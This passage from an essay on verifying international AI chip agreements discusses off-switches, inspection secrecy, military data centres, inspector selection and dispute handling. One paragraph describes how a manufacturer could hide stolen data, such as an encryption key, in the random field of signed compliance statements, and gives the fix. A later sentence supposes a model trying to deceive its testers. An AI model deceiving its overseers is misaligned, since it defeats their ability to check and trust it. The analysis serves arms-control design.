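The simplest way to address the fear of a foreign off-switch is to build chips without one and rely only on verification. An owner could then refuse to answer an illegal or abusive question without losing the use of the chip. This answers most of the sovereignty objection, but both sides would keep chips they could quickly use for forbidden training. A suspicious government would still need to confirm that the design had no hidden off-switch, and would probably want its own engineers to help make the device.

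### Abuse at home

A government could also use the controls against its own citizens. If each chip needed a licence from the state where it was installed, officials could cut off a newspaper's or an opposition party's access to chips and call it a security measure. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to very large uses of AI chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

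Aarne and Petrie would keep the devices out of phones and personal computers and write protections into national laws or constitutions. Constitutional limits help most in countries where courts already restrain the government. Technical limits are harder to ignore than legal ones. For instance, a state could require chips to confirm that they are near an approved landmark server, instead of licensing each chip individually. The server's owner could then exclude a region, but not one particular user's chips within it.

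Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments convinced AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons would control computing anyway, and that shared, open rules would be better than secret national ones. That is plausible, since the United States already restricts who may buy advanced chips. But the argument is about governments that are already alarmed, and it is less reassuring to citizens of a state that would otherwise have had neither the technology to control computing nor an excuse to use it.

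### Showing compliance without showing the model

Inspections also raise the fear that a visitor could copy model weights, customers' records or the code that makes training efficient. Much of a data centre's value is in such files. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that what a state reveals to show its compliance may make it less secure. They regard it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

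Attestation helps because only a signed statement of compliance has to leave the building. Aarne and Petrie emphasise that the owner always knows what each statement reveals, which distinguishes the system from ordinary surveillance.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. Suppose she knows only that a run took between 10^20 and 10^25 operations. She could work out its size to within a factor of about 1.4 with five questions, each asking whether it was above or below a well-chosen number. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance. This would make it harder to investigate a new method of cheating, so the parties would need a procedure for adding questions.

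A more general cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that these proofs currently take too much computation for most AI uses. Tests that need a person to question a model interactively are even harder to keep private, because the model's answers may be sensitive.

When inspectors have to enter a building, its owner can limit what they see through managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. Staff may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers, and inspectors may have to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Inspectors in a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves, which chemical plant inspectors can usually ignore, so the parties would have to agree which surfaces inspectors could examine and which screens and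 cables staff could cover. If staff could cover an entire rack, the owner could hide an unlisted chip in it.

Some checks need the actual code and data, which the owner might bring to computers that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is one version of this. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but list building them as work still to do. Such a cluster would attract thieves, since several countries' most valuable models might pass through it, and the host government could seize it in a crisis. Each side could reduce the risk by bringing only the files needed for one test and watching the machines being wiped afterwards, or by having the tests run in its own building on hardware that the other side had checked.

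Baker is fairly optimistic about secrecy because Washington and Moscow accepted comparable risks when they opened their nuclear bases to each other's inspectors. But an inspector can't carry away a missile's capabilities, whereas a stolen AI model can fit on a small storage device.

### Military data centres

Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI chips for work they won't describe to anyone, and Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover this work all the same. If the agreement instead exempted 50,000 H100s for it, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. Every government would also have a reason to move its most questionable projects into the exempt building.

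Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data centre could be disconnected from all outside networks and release only short signed statements of compliance. A guard could read each statement before taking it outside. This is probably the best available compromise, because the inspectors learn that the chips followed the rules and very little else.

The host might still worry about data the guard couldn't read. Some common types of digital signature contain a random number, and a manufacturer that had kept a copy of the signing key could hide about 32 bytes of stolen data in its place in each signed statement. Getting out a two-terabyte model this way would take more than 60 billion statements, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one. The parties could prevent this by choosing a type of signature that leaves no room for a random number. A treaty's technical annex would have to deal with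 dozens of small problems like this before a general approved the device.

Inspectors would also have to visit occasionally to check the casings. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites, such as missile laboratories, where possible, so that inspectors don't see them when they come to check chips. Existing clusters may already be near such sites, and moving them would take time and draw attention.

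Chips inside weapons are harder for an agreement to cover than chips in a military data centre. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip may be unable to detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is delivering parcels or bombs. An agreement would therefore do better to count these chips and limit how many anyone could assemble into a cluster than to regulate how they are used in the field.

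### Who should inspect?

Nuclear arms control offers two models for overseeing chips. The IAEA sends international inspectors to most of the world's civil nuclear sites, while the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other. Aarne and Petrie would allow either model or a combination.

Rivals have a strong motive to inspect each other carefully, and a government is more likely to believe its own experts. But rivals also have a motive to spy and to exaggerate what they find, and third countries would struggle to judge a dispute in which each side reported only on the other. With 50 member states, having every state inspect every other would also create 2,450 pairings of inspector and inspected state. Few governments could afford that many inspections, and no data centre operator would tolerate them.

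An international body can apply the same procedures everywhere and report to members that have no intelligence services of their own, but some of its inspectors may spy for their home governments. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the report made it much harder to dismiss similar complaints from other governments. Under IAEA agreements, a state may object to a proposed inspector, which protects it against some spies, but it could abuse this right by rejecting everyone with the skills to catch it cheating.

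Combining the two models seems most promising for chips. Mixed teams could include experts from each rival bloc and from a few uninvolved countries, who would all sign the same record of what they measured. They would note any disagreement about what the measurements meant in separate signed comments. A team member secretly altering a chip during a visit would be a serious danger, so the host should film the inspectors just as they film the host. The body would also need funding that no single member could withhold, because otherwise the largest contributor could win an argument by refusing to pay.

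### When the parties dispute the evidence

Even honest inspectors will sometimes suspect an honest owner. A limit of 10^25 operations might require 73,000 chip checks a year. If one normal chip in 10,000 looked as though someone had opened it, perhaps because of rough handling, inspectors would wrongly suspect about seven chips a year. They should therefore examine a suspicious chip a second time before accusing its owner.

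Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, samples from an inspection go to at least two laboratories. Inspectors can't divide a chip like a chemical sample, and taking detailed images of its circuits may destroy it. They could instead seal the chip in front of its owner and have experts from both sides examine it together, step by step. If the same rack held several suspect chips, inspectors could also send some to each laboratory.

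A chip's owner may refuse to hand it over, citing military secrecy. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal a violation in itself, as well as grounds for suspecting a worse one. The other parties would then not have to prove what was inside. But the rule would also let a hostile government demand access to one secret site after another and denounce every refusal. To limit such abuse, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. A similar rule for chips would avoid waiting for a majority to approve each visit.

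Evidence from intelligence agencies is the hardest to judge. Baker and colleagues include it among their layers of verification but warn that third parties can't easily verify it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Washington may have been protecting its sources, but the delay let Russia complain that it did not know what it was accused of, and allied governments had to take the charge largely on trust.

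An agency could instead give inspectors a location without explaining how it found it, and let them collect evidence that they can show to everyone. The visit might still expose the source, especially if only a few people knew about the site. The inspectors would also need the independence to say that a tip was wrong, although they couldn't stop a powerful government from acting anyway. In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

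Rivals might also distrust evidence about AI itself. If a developer reported that its model had tried to deceive its testers, a rival might suspect a trick to slow it down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a data centre that already keeps verifiable records could use them to prove that such an incident had happened. Experts could still disagree about how dangerous the model's behaviour was.

### Starting with less at stake

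Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites alone before they allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and they opened their long-range missiles to inspection only later. Each step gave officials experience with foreign visitors before more important secrets were at stake.

States could approach chips in the same way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if few controlled chips were available, developers could reserve them for testing finished models, and other countries could verify the results. This would require no off-switch or visits to military sites, and a state that disliked the experience could stop. Engineers from rival states would learn which of their fears were justified. A successful trial would be weaker evidence of how a government would behave once cheating could win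 it a decisive advantage, because participants would have had little reason to cheat in the trial.
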